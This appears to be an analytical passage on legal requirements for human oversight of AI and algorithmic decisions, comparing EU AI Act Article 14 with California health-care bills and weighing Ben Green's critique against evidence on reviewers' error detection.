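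The rule's effect depends on what "separately" means. A recital to the Act, reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The rule would do little if the operator just asked a colleague to agree with an identification. Each person should record an answer before hearing the other's, but the article doesn't require this.

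The rule also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if a second check is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the second check where people most need it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate.

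The delay is partly because the technical standards were not ready. A system that conforms to an official EU standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, so a standard on oversight could largely settle what "effectively" means. The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline on human oversight that discusses the article paragraph by paragraph. The Commission's website has a short summary of the article, which is not legally binding.

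The article's wording would fit a standard that requires providers to test overseers with wrong outputs and publish the results, or one that requires only documents and training.

| | AB 3030 | SB 1120 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may review | any licensed or certified health care provider | a physician or other professional competent in the clinical issue | people the organisation assigns, and at least two for some biometric matches |
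| What they must examine | the message | the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and circumstances | not specified, but they must be able to interpret the output |
| Minimum time | none | none | none |
| Measuring missed errors | not required | not required, though insurers must review the software's performance | not required |

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that laws like these require oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide. Of the 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents he examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

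Green argues that rules on "solely" automated decisions are easy to avoid, since an institution can add a person who approves everything. The rules also change nothing where a person already makes the final decision, as judges and child welfare workers usually do.

Giving people real discretion doesn't solve the problem, in his view, because they often use it badly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, frequently override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

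None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight. Most suggest that the reviewer must be free to disagree with the software, but the judges already had that freedom. Green counted the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act among these policies.

Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a doubtful system easier to adopt. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The county argued that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers were willing to use their own discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing, reasoning that judges could decide how much weight to give them. He adds that when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

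Green also cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, so the county's confidence may have had some basis. It is more useful to ask why its staff did better than the judges. But a law that only requires discretion treats both groups as equally reliable.

### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

Green's alternative would still allow algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It would also need evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval through a democratic process.

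*AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Health's analysis of a California bill on AI in health care, describes a 2023 experiment in which clinicians used X-rays to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They were right 73% of the time without help and 76% to 78% of the time with a carefully designed AI model. With a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, they were right only 62% of the time. Explaining how the model had reached its answer did not prevent this drop in accuracy.

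On these figures, clinicians gain about four percentage points from a good model and lose 11 from a biased one. A hospital would do better without its model if the model were this biased for more than about 27% of patients. The hospital couldn't work this out from knowing that a clinician makes the final diagnosis.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments on doctors had mixed results, and none involved officials deciding on benefits or bail. An agency that wanted to use AI for those decisions would need to run a trial with its own staff and cases.

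Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers may do better in such a trial than in their ordinary work if the trial contains many errors. The result may also be out of date as soon as the supplier updates the software. The EU's patent rule schedules repeated evaluations, but they assess the software and not the people who rely on it.

Green's standard is also stricter for the new process than for the old one. An agency that fails it will continue to have officials decide alone, though it may never have measured how often they are wrong. For a fair comparison, the agency could run the software for three months without showing anyone its recommendations, then show them to half the staff. The first stage would measure how often officials and the software each make mistakes, and the second would test whether officials decide better with the software's advice.

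### What review can do at a low detection rate

Reviewers might be worth having even if they miss most errors. *Better together*, Corrêa's 2025 article on the AI Act, identifies several claims that people make for human oversight, including that it reduces bias and error and that it makes a person accountable. Green's evidence mainly concerns the claim about bias and error.

Oversight can also give people a way to challenge a decision. The patient who needs a knee scan knows that the insurer has refused it and that she has finished her physiotherapy, so her doctor can phone the physician named in the refusal and point to page 14. The physician no longer has to find a rare mistake among hundreds of sound recommendations, because the doctor has shown them where it is.

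Green objects that a right to human review after the decision puts the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. He also doubts that the second decision will be better, since people judge algorithms badly. The first point is strong, especially for a patient whose condition gets worse during the appeal. The second is less convincing when the patient brings new information, because the physician then judges a fact about physiotherapy, which is much easier than judging an algorithm.

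This defence works only if people can tell that something has gone wrong. Someone who has lost a job or been refused a scan can tell, but a parent who receives a reassuring message about a stomach virus can't, nor can a patient who reads a fluent mistranslation. Human review is therefore easier to justify on these grounds in SB 1120 and SB 947 than in AB 3030, where review also removes the notice that might have prompted the patient to ask questions.

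It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible only if the reviewer can refuse to follow the software and the institution remains responsible too. California already bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in court, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575, the bill that the Assembly Committee on Health analysed, would also have barred companies from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI relieved them of liability.

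The bill would also have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding the software. The March 2026 version required employers to give clinicians information about each tool with "ample time" to decide whether and how to use it, a rare mention of the reviewer's time. Hospitals, insurers and the California Medical Association opposed that version, arguing that it was too broad and would leave clinicians less time for patients.

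Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected to having the Labor Commissioner, who would have handled retaliation complaints, decide questions about clinical standards. His veto message did not discuss the liability provision. He also signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. A nurse who overrides the hospital's software therefore has a law that supports her judgement, but not the specific protection against punishment for using it. This is close to what Green warned about, since the law emphasises her responsibility without giving her much more power.

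Finally, reviewers who miss most individual errors may still notice when a system breaks down. Suppose an update makes an insurer's software misread dates, so it treats current prescriptions as expired and recommends refusing them all. If a physician has just a 5% chance of noticing and reporting the problem in each file, physicians would miss 19 out of 20 isolated errors that were equally hard to spot, but the chance that someone has reported this problem after 60 files is about 95%.

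The calculation assumes that each file gives an independent chance of noticing the problem. Even 600 files may not be enough to reveal a problem that everybody overlooks, like the acronyms in the post-editing experiment. Someone must also collect the reports and be able to stop the system.

Article 14 fits this purpose better than it fits the correction of single errors, because it requires that overseers be able to watch for malfunctions and stop the system. An institution that wants only this kind of warning doesn't need a person to approve every output. If the insurer's physicians checked one file in ten, they would be as likely to raise the alarm within 600 files as they would be within 60 if they checked every file. For an insurer that handles 2,000 requests a day, the delay would be a few hours.
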